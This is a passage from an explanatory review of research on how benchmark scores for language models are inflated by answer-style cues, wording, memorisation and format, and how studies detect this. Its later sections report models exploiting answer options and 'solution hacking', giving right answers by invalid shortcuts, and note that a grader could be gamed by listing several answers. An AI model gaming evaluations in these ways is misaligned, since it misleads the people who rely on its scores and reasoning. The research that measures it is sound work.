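To check whether cleaning changed how models compare, the researchers then ranked 14 open models on both the full test and the cleaned one. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. A high correlation is expected because the cleaned test is part of the full one. Random sets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full test, and 8 per cent of them fell below 0.915, so the ranking changed no more than it might have after a random cut. The largest of the 14 models has only 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest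 models.

### Filtering without a list of cues

Audit-Prune can only remove cues that someone has thought to measure. AFLite, an older algorithm, doesn't need the cues to be specified in advance. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a test of common sense, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) explained its theory and applied it more widely. AFLite turns each item into an embedding and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. An item's predictability is the share of the classifiers not trained on it that get its label right. The algorithm removes the most predictable items and repeats the process.

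On SNLI, filtering cut a strong model's accuracy from 92 to 62 per cent. Le Bras and colleagues also found that training on the filtered data, only a third of the original size, could make a model rely less on shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 28 to 46 per cent on one type of item designed to defeat a word-matching shortcut.

AFLite cannot distinguish an item with a cue from one that is simply easy. If it removes both, the test becomes harder but not necessarily a better measure of the ability. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which adapts AFLite to filter test sets, gives a similar warning in its title.

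Namjoo and colleagues used both algorithms to cut TruthfulQA to 476 pairs and then ran their six-feature audit on the results. The AUC was 0.528 after Audit-Prune, 0.603 after AFLite and 0.715 after random removal. The comparison favoured Audit-Prune because it used the same measure that Audit-Prune tries to reduce. A fairer comparison would use a classifier that played no part in either method, such as the model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned on options alone, which scored 83 per cent on the full two-option test.

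### A test with the cues reversed

If a model has learned to associate negation and hedging with truth, it should do badly when false answers have those features. Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write pairs of true and false answers to test this, and kept 131. The true answers are plain statements of seven to ten words, while the false ones are longer, open with a negation and contain a hedge. In a pair about juice cleanses, the true answer begins "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously" and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second model checked which answers were true, and the researchers then checked every pair against sources.

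They trained nine classifiers to judge from an answer's embedding whether it was true. Each used embeddings from a different language model. Five of them did significantly better on the reversed pairs after training on the cleaned set than after training on the full one:

| Source of the embeddings | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on a random 476 | Trained on the cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
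| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 24% | 45% |
| BGE-large | 34% | 35% | 46% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 43% | 40% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 33% | 58% |
| ModernBERT-base | 62% | 46% | 73% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the classifier that scored 27 per cent chose the false answer most of the time. Training on a random 476 pairs did not help, which suggests that the improvement came from removing the right pairs. The other four classifiers did not change significantly, and none of the nine did on a second set of 131 pairs, for which Claude was told to write naturally and ignore style.

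Two of the five classifiers still scored below 50 per cent after cleaning, so they may still have been following some of the cues. The experiment also provides little evidence about chatbots that take the test in the ordinary way, because these classifiers learned to recognise true answers from TruthfulQA's own answers, and a chatbot may never have trained on them.

### Rewriting the options

Editing the options keeps every question, but it can replace one cue with another. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, Ermilov (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 505 four-option questions. In the first version, the correct option was the longest in more than 55 per cent of questions, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The word "always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones. The prompt included an instruction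 to balance the lengths, but the correct option was the longest in two of the prompt's three examples.

Ermilov lengthened 136 wrong options, which reduced the 55 per cent to 43.2 per cent. Ermilov also added "may" to 13 wrong options, so that the word no longer distinguished right options from wrong ones. Replacing "always" with synonyms such as "invariably" and "necessarily" was less successful, because these also appear only in wrong options. A guesser can still reject any option that contains an absolute word.

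Ermilov argues that the remaining cues should not affect comparisons between models, because all models see the same questions, but some models may use the cues more than others. The 72 models in the evaluation chose the longest option 38 to 47 per cent of the time. A model that answered every question correctly would choose it about 43 per cent of the time, so we cannot tell from these figures which models relied on length. The length cue is also stronger in the hard questions than in the medium ones, which may be partly why models did better on the hard ones.

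### Checking items against writing rules

BenchMarker, the toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, looks for a wider range of faults. It makes three checks on each item:

- *Contamination.* A web search looks for the item, and a language model decides whether the results contain a copy.
- *Shortcuts.* Three models answer without the question and then guess what the question was. BenchMarker flags the item if they choose the right option but guess the wrong question.
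- *Writing faults.* Language models check the item against the 19-rule rubric.

Balepur and colleagues tested the toolkit against about 8,000 human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best models scored 0.61 for shortcuts, 0.53 for writing faults in AI benchmarks and 0.44 for contamination. Individual flags are therefore unreliable, but the totals can show which benchmarks have the most problems. BenchMarker found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA's items online and at least two writing faults in every HellaSwag item. Questions from student exams had far fewer writing faults than questions written by crowd workers or language models.

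Writing faults affected rankings as well as scores. When the researchers removed items with two or more faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third to first among ten models, and the ranking changed more than when they removed items at random. Removing items with shortcuts did not change the ranking.

However, BenchMarker counts very few successes as shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, its three models chose the right answer without seeing the question 83 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent remained after it excluded cases where they had guessed the question correctly. TruthfulQA's answers often repeat the question, so it is easy to guess the question from an answer such as "The largest animal in Loch Ness is probably the European eel". A model could choose this answer because of the word "probably" and still guess the question correctly, so the true share of shortcuts may be higher than 6 per cent.

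BenchMarker also shows that repairs can introduce new faults. When MMLU-Pro added wrong options to MMLU's questions, the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10 to 22 per cent. In one such item, the listed answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change". Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to fix the writing faults in TruthfulQA. The share of items with two or more faults fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new fault.

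### What pruning cannot remove

Pruning leaves the remaining items unchanged, so it avoids new faults of this kind, but it also cannot fix a wrong answer key or stop a model from recalling a memorised item. Every pair in TruthfulQA-476 comes from the public test, so models may have memorised some of them. An audit of the answers alone will miss any cue that depends on the question and answer together.

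Pruning can also change what a test measures. Audit-Prune kept 14 of TruthfulQA's 16 pairs about misquotations, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad because every category kept at least one pair, but superstitions are a central example of the falsehoods TruthfulQA was designed to catch. Audit-Prune probably removed many of the superstition pairs because their true answer is that nothing happens. The smaller test is also less precise. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error rises from about 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points.

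Another option is to add questions where the misconception is negative and the true answer is affirmative. For example, many people believe that goldfish cannot remember anything for more than a few seconds, but they can remember things for months. With enough questions like this, choosing the negative answer would no longer help, and the superstitions could stay in the test. This takes more work than pruning, because someone has to check that each new answer is true.

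## Experiments that change the form and keep the substance

Audits and pruning don't show whether a model relies on cues when it can see the whole question. One way to test this is to edit the wording, keep the problem and its right answer the same, and measure how much accuracy changes. Srikanth and Rudinger instead kept the wording of a sentence and changed the facts around it.

If someone pads option D of the coat question to read "It is 20 per cent lower, because the shop takes a fifth off the price on the label", the right answer is still C. A model that does the sum should still choose C, but one that picks the longest option will switch to D. If the same kind of edit lowers accuracy on a whole benchmark from 80 to 70 per cent, ten points of the original score depended on the wrong options being short.

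That conclusion holds only if the edit has not made the problem harder. An edit can keep the right answer the same and still add difficulty, for example by giving the model more to read. Researchers usually check that the answer is unchanged, but they check the difficulty less often.

### Longer and shorter options

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o write a longer version of every option in MMLU and ARC, with instructions not to hint at the answer. They then swapped in one long option at a time. In a question about the capital of France, "Berlin" might gain a remark about its culture and landmarks while the other three cities stayed as they were. These are the results on MMLU:

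| Model | Original options | One wrong option lengthened | Right option lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 36.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7% | 55.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 75.6% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 53.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 70.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 83.3% | 89.7% |

The falls in score are better evidence than the rises. A longer right option may contain extra facts that help a model recognise it, and GPT-4o was given the answer when it wrote the long versions, so it may have added hints. But adding a remark about Berlin's landmarks to a wrong option gives a model no reason to think that Berlin is the capital of France. Zhao and colleagues also checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in only one. Scores fell by 24 points for the smallest model, about 10 for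 Qwen2.5 72B and 2 for GPT-4o.

When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all three wrong options, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 78.8 to 82.4 per cent and GPT-4o's hardly changed. A model that always favoured longer options would have done worse. These models seem instead to favour an option that stands out from the rest, which after this edit was the short, correct one.

None of the seven models reasoned at length before answering. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, included two that did, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their questions show a photograph, of a bird for example, and ask which of four descriptions fits it. GPT-4o wrote a long and a short version of each description, and the short one was about half the length and mentioned two or three visible features. The table gives accuracy on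 bird photographs when the descriptions did not name the species:

| Model | All four long | All four short | Only the right one short | Only the right one long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues measure the bias relative to a baseline in which all four descriptions are long. That baseline probably exaggerates the loss when only the right description is short, because a short description gives the model fewer features to match with the photograph. A baseline in which all four are short is fairer, since the right description is then equally short in both conditions. Relative to that baseline, GPT-4o loses 18 points, o4-mini loses 22 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses none. Longer wrong descriptions also contain more features that don't match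 the photograph, so if they affect the question's difficulty, they should make it easier.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed the bias, losing 12 points on the same comparison with photographs of dogs. The model o4-mini reasons before answering, but it lost more than GPT-4o on both sets, so reasoning did not remove the bias.

Length mattered less when the model had more information. GPT-4o's loss on birds shrank from 18 points to 6 when the descriptions named the species, and the length bias grew when Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the photographs. This suggests that models rely on length mainly when they are unsure.

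### "None of the other answers"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, edit the questions more drastically, replacing the right option with "none of the other answers". A model can then no longer succeed by recognising the right answer's wording, whether from style or from memory. In the coat question, a model that computes 96 would not find "4 per cent lower" among the options and would choose the new option.

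Many models did very badly on the edited questions. On one of the tests, nine of 16 models had chance-corrected scores below zero, which is worse than random guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.51, o3-mini 0.47 and GPT-3.5 Turbo −0.48. With three options, a model that never chose "none", the correct answer, would score (0 − 1/3) / (2/3), or −0.5, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have avoided it almost entirely. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs, where the models they tested chose "none of the above" only 3 to 33.5 per cent of the time when it was the right answer.

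The usual reply, which has considerable merit, is that a "none" question is harder. To answer an ordinary item, a model only has to find the best of the four options, but to answer "none" it has to reject each of the other three outright. Suppose a student always recognises the right answer when it is listed and, when it is missing, rejects any given wrong option nine times out of ten. If those judgements are independent, the student would score 100 per cent on the original questions and 0.9³, or 73 per cent, on the edited ones. The score would fall by 27 points even though the student didn't rely on style or on a memorised item.

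A model may also avoid "none" because it was seldom the right answer in the exams it saw in training. That would be a habit based on the form of tests, but not the one the edit is meant to expose. The edit shows whether a model knows an answer well enough to notice that it is missing, but not how much of the original score came from wording.

### Adding a red herring

Other experiments edit the question and keep the answers the same. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added a red herring to each of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, a short passage that looks relevant but does not affect the answer or the worked solution. The typical problem has 226 words, and the red herring adds 37. Thirty-eight models answered the original and edited versions five times, with and without a request to explain, which produced about 45,000 scored answers. A separate model graded most of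 them against a verified answer, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6 per cent of a sample.

The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points with or without the red herring, so it did not reduce the red herring's effect.

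Among responses to prompts that asked for an explanation, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9 to 45.9 per cent when the red herring was added. The share whose final answer followed from the reasoning shown hardly changed, going from 85.9 to 84.6 per cent. The wrong answers therefore looked much like the right ones, and a reader who checked only whether the steps led to the conclusion would have missed most of the decline in correct reasoning.

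The claim in Akimitsu's title about confidence has weaker support. In a separate exercise, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on average. If the red herring had no effect on the ratings, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. A difficulty rating also differs from a probability of being right.

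Akimitsu's repeated attempts are a better guide to a model's confidence because they show how often its answers agree. On the problems that asked for an explanation, adding the red herring lowered accuracy by 13 points but lowered the agreement score only from 0.878 to 0.869. Models with no reasoning mode even became slightly more consistent. Akimitsu ran the models at settings that leave most of them little room to vary, so high agreement is unsurprising, but the score would still have given almost no warning of the drop in accuracy.

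Akimitsu also reports that the red herring lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy, by 17.6 points on the quarter rated easiest and 6.1 points on the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because, in 42 per cent of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter, the model gave no correct answer even without the red herring, so accuracy on those pairs could not fall. Once Akimitsu excluded such pairs, the trend was only marginally significant.

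The experiment is strong evidence that models are easy to distract, but weaker evidence that their scores on the clean problems came from recall. Akimitsu argues that the 12 points separate recalling a familiar pattern from working out the answer. But deciding which facts matter is part of solving a problem, and a red herring makes that part harder. Economics students might lose marks to the same passages, but the study did not test any students. The models' difficulty ratings cannot stand in for student results, because they are only weakly related to which problems the models actually solve.

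### Rewording the question

A paraphrase adds nothing to the problem, so it should come closer to the ideal edit. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compared paraphrases with typing errors and other disturbances on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. The table shows how many points the most damaging edit of each kind cost, averaged over the benchmarks:

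| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, altered spacing, missing words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Except for GPT-5, these models lost less than a point when the questions were paraphrased, which suggests that their scores don't depend heavily on exact phrasing. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made some questions easier by using more standard language.

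Typing errors cause larger losses, but these are weaker evidence about cues because a question full of typos can be harder to read even when it keeps all the information needed for the answer. An automatic judge, with human annotators for the riskiest edits, found that 99.8 per cent of the edited questions kept that information. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step improved its accuracy but only reduced its average loss on the worst edits of this kind from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

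An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Imagine two models that score 60 per cent on every version of a test. One always gets the same 60 questions right out of 100. The other gets each question right in 60 per cent of its wordings, so a different set comes out right each time. Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by dividing the variance of the marks, where a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0:

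total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of the same question

The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both imaginary models. All of it lies between questions for the model with stable answers, and between wordings for the other. In the real data, wordings accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each version only once, so the wording shares include any random variation between runs. A single edit also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases.

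Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, report much larger effects from rewording. They collected school mathematics problems that five small models had answered wrongly. For each one, they found a problem with similar grammar that the model had solved, and had Llama 3 rewrite the failed problem in the same style with simpler sentences. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model and benchmark. They conclude that many errors come from unfamiliar syntax rather than weak mathematics.

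The design cannot support that conclusion because only the failed problems were reworded, so accuracy could not fall. Even if rewording changed some answers at random, some failures would become successes, and the test would miss any successes that would have become failures. Rewording the solved problems too would have shown the net effect.

The rewriting may also have made the problems easier by stating the quantities more plainly. One annotator checked ten pairs and found the meaning unchanged in all of them, but all ten were cases where the model succeeded after the rewriting.

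Williamson and colleagues also found that failed problems scored higher on a measure of grammatical complexity, with a clear difference on GSM8K. The largest part of that measure is a count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the problem. Problems with more of these often need more steps, so the link with failure may have little to do with grammar.

Zhao and colleagues made a smaller edit, replacing only the names and objects in GSM8K problems, and GPT-4o's score fell from 86.7 to 79.5 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 83.5 to 82.0 per cent when the new words were close in meaning, such as "banana" for "apple", and to 70.7 per cent when they were fantastical, such as "alien gemstone". The arithmetic should be unchanged, but a language model made the replacements and the hand check covered only the lengthened options, so some of the stranger problems may no longer have made sense.

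### Wording or memory?

A model may do worse on reworded questions because it relied on the original wording or because it had memorised the questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried to measure these two effects separately in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* To test reliance on wording, they had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions in two ways, once as a paraphrase and once with the key people or things described instead of named. Six models averaged 61.5 per cent on the originals, 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the versions with descriptions.

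To test for memorisation, they took 513 other MMLU questions, hid one wrong option in each, told the model which option was right, and asked it to write the missing one. A model that has never seen a question is unlikely to reproduce a wrong option exactly, yet the models did so 14 per cent of the time on average. In a second test, they removed one word from the question and asked the model to fill it in.

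Reddy and Karmakar conclude that 72.5 per cent of the questions show signs of memorisation. That figure is far too high, because it counts any option that matches half of the original words and any correctly restored word. A fluent reader can often supply a missing word from the context, and anyone who sees the options 2, 4 and 8 might guess that the fourth is 16.

Comparing how much accuracy models lose on memorised and unmemorised questions after rewording would help separate the effects of memory and wording. If models lost accuracy mainly on questions whose options they could reproduce, memory would be the likely cause. Reddy and Karmakar cannot make this comparison because they used different questions for the rewording and the memory probes.

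Some of Reddy and Karmakar's figures also look wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29 per cent on the original questions, barely above chance, and GPT-4o scored 59 per cent, compared with the 85 per cent that Zhao and colleagues measured on MMLU. The average loss on the indirect versions is 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option or word exactly, although it matched half the words of an option more often than any other model. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a special kind of memorisation, but a fault in how their program read the model's answers could produce the same pattern.

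Private questions rule out memorisation more reliably. Akimitsu's problems do not appear in any public source in their present form, and each model was tested on the same problem with and without the red herring. Anything a model had memorised about a problem would have helped it on both versions, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the 12-point loss.

### An opening that calls up reasoning

In all these experiments, changing the form makes a model look worse or shows that its score was too high. Changing the form can also reveal an ability that the score did not reflect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to answer questions. The researchers supplied the first two tokens of the model's response and let it write the rest.

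The best opening for Olmo-3-7B, an open model, was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42 to 78 per cent. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75 per cent. The opening "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent.

Wang and colleagues found these openings without an answer key. They listed 20 that the model was already likely to produce, had it attempt 30 training problems 16 times with each, and kept the opening that led to the most agreement among the final answers.

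The openings led to longer responses, which might have explained the gain, since a model that writes more has more room to work through the problem. But Wang and colleagues found that some other openings produced responses twice as long as "Okay" did and led to lower scores than no opening. When they cut off all responses at the same length, "Okay" still scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

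"Okay" contains no mathematics, so its effect must come from what the model has learned to associate with it. In one stage of Olmo's training data, 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with that word. To test the association, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of the training on a smaller scale. With "Chicken" as the opening, the resulting model's accuracy was 37.2 per cent. A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4 per cent with the same opening and tended to start writing about chickens. In another run, they placed "Okay" before short questions in the training data. Opening with "Okay" then made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent.

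An instruction can work in the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. The prompt "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17 per cent accuracy, up from 6 per cent, and "Think step by step" gave 15 per cent.

The base model could solve many more problems than its 42 per cent suggested, but it needed a particular form to do so. A model that fails a reworded question in the other experiments may likewise have the ability to solve it, but the new wording may not elicit that ability. A controlled edit can therefore show that performance depends on form, but not that the ability is missing.

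The effect has limits. Wang and colleagues found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the models in their data experiments had trained on many reasoning traces with similar beginnings. The effect also depended on timing. When they inserted "Okay" at the start of one of the first two paragraphs of a response, accuracy was about 70 per cent, but from the third paragraph on it was 30 per cent or less, below the 38 per cent the model scored without it in that test. Responses that looked like reasoning were not always accurate either. The opening "Problem" led to responses that resembled documents about reasoning, and accuracy was 6.3 per cent. In one example the model restated the task and listed steps without calculating the answer.

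### What a model learns from another model's traces

Developers often train a small model on reasoning traces written by a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The small model might learn the stronger one's reasoning method or only its writing style.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged reasoning traces before training a small model on them. Using traces with wrong answers or removing typical reasoning words made little difference to the trained model's performance. How the steps fit together mattered much more. This would make sense if the model could already carry out most individual steps and mainly learned how to organise them, including when to go back and check. If so, the form of the traces taught something useful even when the content was wrong.

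Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, are more sceptical. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with six smaller models trained on its traces, using arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems for which they had human response times. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for the problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The smaller models wrote about as much as DeepSeek-R1 overall, but their correlation was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 for comparable models without this training.

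Hu and colleagues conclude that the smaller models copied the length of the traces without the reasoning behind it. Their own accuracy figures give reason to doubt this. The distilled models averaged 90.0 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for the models without distillation, and on syllogisms the average rose from 83.9 to 96.4 per cent. The distilled models had learned something that helped them solve problems, even though they were worse at matching their effort to the difficulty. Human response times are also an imperfect standard for judging that effort, because a problem that takes a person a long time may not take a model many steps.

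## Free-form answers, graded derivations and checked proofs

Free-form questions remove most answer-style cues, since a model that is given no options cannot pick the longest one. The coat question then only asks how the final price compares with the original, and the model has to produce "4 per cent lower" itself. But someone still has to decide whether "96 per cent of the old price" counts as the same answer, and a right answer can still come from a guess or a half-remembered formula.

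### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues address the first difficulty with answer matching. The model under test answers in free form. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. The response must cover everything in the reference but may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches a reference answer of "dog". Numbers must agree to within 1 per cent. The matcher does not have to solve the problem, so its task is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference.

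To compare grading methods, they measured how well each one agreed with a trusted grader, using a statistic called Scott's pi:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If *m* is the average share of answers that the two graders mark as correct, *P*ₑ is *m*² + (1 − *m*)². A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance is needed because a useless grader can often agree with a good one. If 70 per cent of a model's answers are right, a grader that marks everything as right will agree with a perfect grader 70 per cent of the time, but *m* is 0.85, *P*ₑ is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

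The first comparison tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The trusted grader was a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions.

| Grading method | Agreement with the trusted grader (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge with no reference answer | 0.72 |
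| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The true-or-false format produced almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50 per cent against 52, but the two methods counted different questions as correctly answered. Two methods can therefore give a model similar scores while supporting different conclusions about what it can do.

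The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice, because the matcher and the trusted grader marked the same response, while the multiple-choice mark came from a separate attempt at the question. A model that answers inconsistently would lower the agreement even if the format had no effect. However, in 85 per cent of the multiple-choice errors, the model got credit for a question that it failed in free form, and inconsistency alone would not produce such a lopsided result.

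Most MATH answers are numbers or expressions, which are easy to compare. To test grading of answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from four models on MMLU-Pro and about 800 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They kept only the questions that had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that compared responses with the reference answer agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and larger models did as well as the humans. The human graders also compared responses with the reference answer, so the result shows that a model can replace a human grader for this task, though a wrong reference answer would mislead both.

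Changing the format also changed the ranking of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces moved down the ranking on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout moved down on GPQA-Diamond, while some small commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60 per cent.

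Answer matching also has drawbacks. Dropping unsuitable questions removed more than half of the data, with the largest losses in law, history and psychology. The matcher's instructions also allow a response to contain extra possible answers, so a model might earn marks by listing several. Chandak and colleagues did not test attempts to exploit the matcher.

### Options before or after the reasoning

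Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared answer formats on a larger scale, with 25 open models and 15 benchmarks. They used four main formats:

- The model sees the options and then reasons.
- The model reasons and answers without ever seeing options.
- The model reasons first, then sees the options and chooses one.
- "None of the above" replaces one of the options, which is sometimes the right one.

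Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning than when they saw none. Guessing explains part of this. A model that solves 60 per cent of questions in free form and guesses the rest from four options would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70 per cent. But most reasoning models gained more than guessing would give them. Some small models did worse with options than without, apparently because the wrong options misled them.

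A model can use the options by calculating an answer and choosing the nearest one. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B calculated an entropy change of 2.88, found no such option and chose 3.2, but the right answer was 0. Raman and colleagues found this tactic in only about 23 per cent of the cases where a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them.

Free-form grading may have been too strict, which would also widen the gap. A program extracted the answers by pattern matching and rejected numbers with inaccurate extra digits. To allow for this, Raman and colleagues counted a model as right if it either answered correctly in free form or chose the correct option after it finished reasoning. Even then, the three largest models without a reasoning mode scored higher when they saw the options from the start.

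So seeing the options during the reasoning helped these models. Raman and colleagues call this exploitation, but some of it may be legitimate. A student whose result is not among the options can look for an arithmetic mistake and correct it. This is a real skill, but it doesn't help when someone asks a chatbot a question without options.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Without options, a model can still guess. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied what they call solution hacking. A solution is hacked if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, the model replaces the reasoning that the problem is meant to test with an invalid shortcut. They ask three questions about each suspect solution:

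1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
2. Does it bypass the ability being tested, rather than use that ability in an unexpected way?
3. Does the reasoning fail to establish the answer, for example by showing only that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

If the answer to all three is yes, the solution is a hack. In one example, a problem asked for a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The model guessed from these terms that the formula involved the golden ratio, checked that it fitted and gave it as the answer. The formula was right, but matching a few terms does not prove it.

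Ren and colleagues had 21 specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, one specialist per solution. The specialists judged 35 per cent to be hacks, but the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the sample. They then used the labels to build a detector, in which three language models vote on each solution without being shown whether its answer is right.

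The detector flagged 2.2 per cent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 per cent of those to competition problems and 37.4 per cent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, which earn no marks. Among solutions that earned marks on the two harder sets, the detector flagged between 8.2 and 44.1 per cent, depending on the model.

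Derivation-adjusted accuracy counts only answers that are both right and not hacked:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of credited answers judged hacked)

For GPT-5.5, this is 48.1 × (1 − 0.21), or 38.0 per cent. The table shows five of the eleven models:

| Model | Accuracy | Credited answers judged hacked | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
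| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on accuracy and third after the adjustment, but the detector is too unreliable to establish the order. On the labelled sample, it found only 61 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage because it was one of the three voting models. No model voted on its own solutions, so both other models had to agree before a Gemini solution counted as hacked.

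Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the detector missed more hacks than it falsely reported. That was true of the labelled sample, where hacks were common, but false reports could outnumber misses where hacks are rarer. A separate correction, based on an earlier version of the detector, does support the lower bounds. It raised the estimate for the three strongest models at the time in every subject, for example from about 13 to 22 per cent in physics. But they made no such correction for credited answers alone, so the 21 per cent figure for GPT-5.5 could be too high or too low.

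They also tested whether models could derive the answers when required to. Under the strictest instruction, three models had to plan the derivation in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline any problem they could not solve rigorously. The models declined 22.5 per cent of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent. Derivation-adjusted accuracy also fell, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent, so the instruction suppressed some sound solutions along with the hacks. On competition mathematics, a different instruction, to show that the answer had to be right, raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent, so the models could sometimes supply a derivation they would otherwise have skipped.

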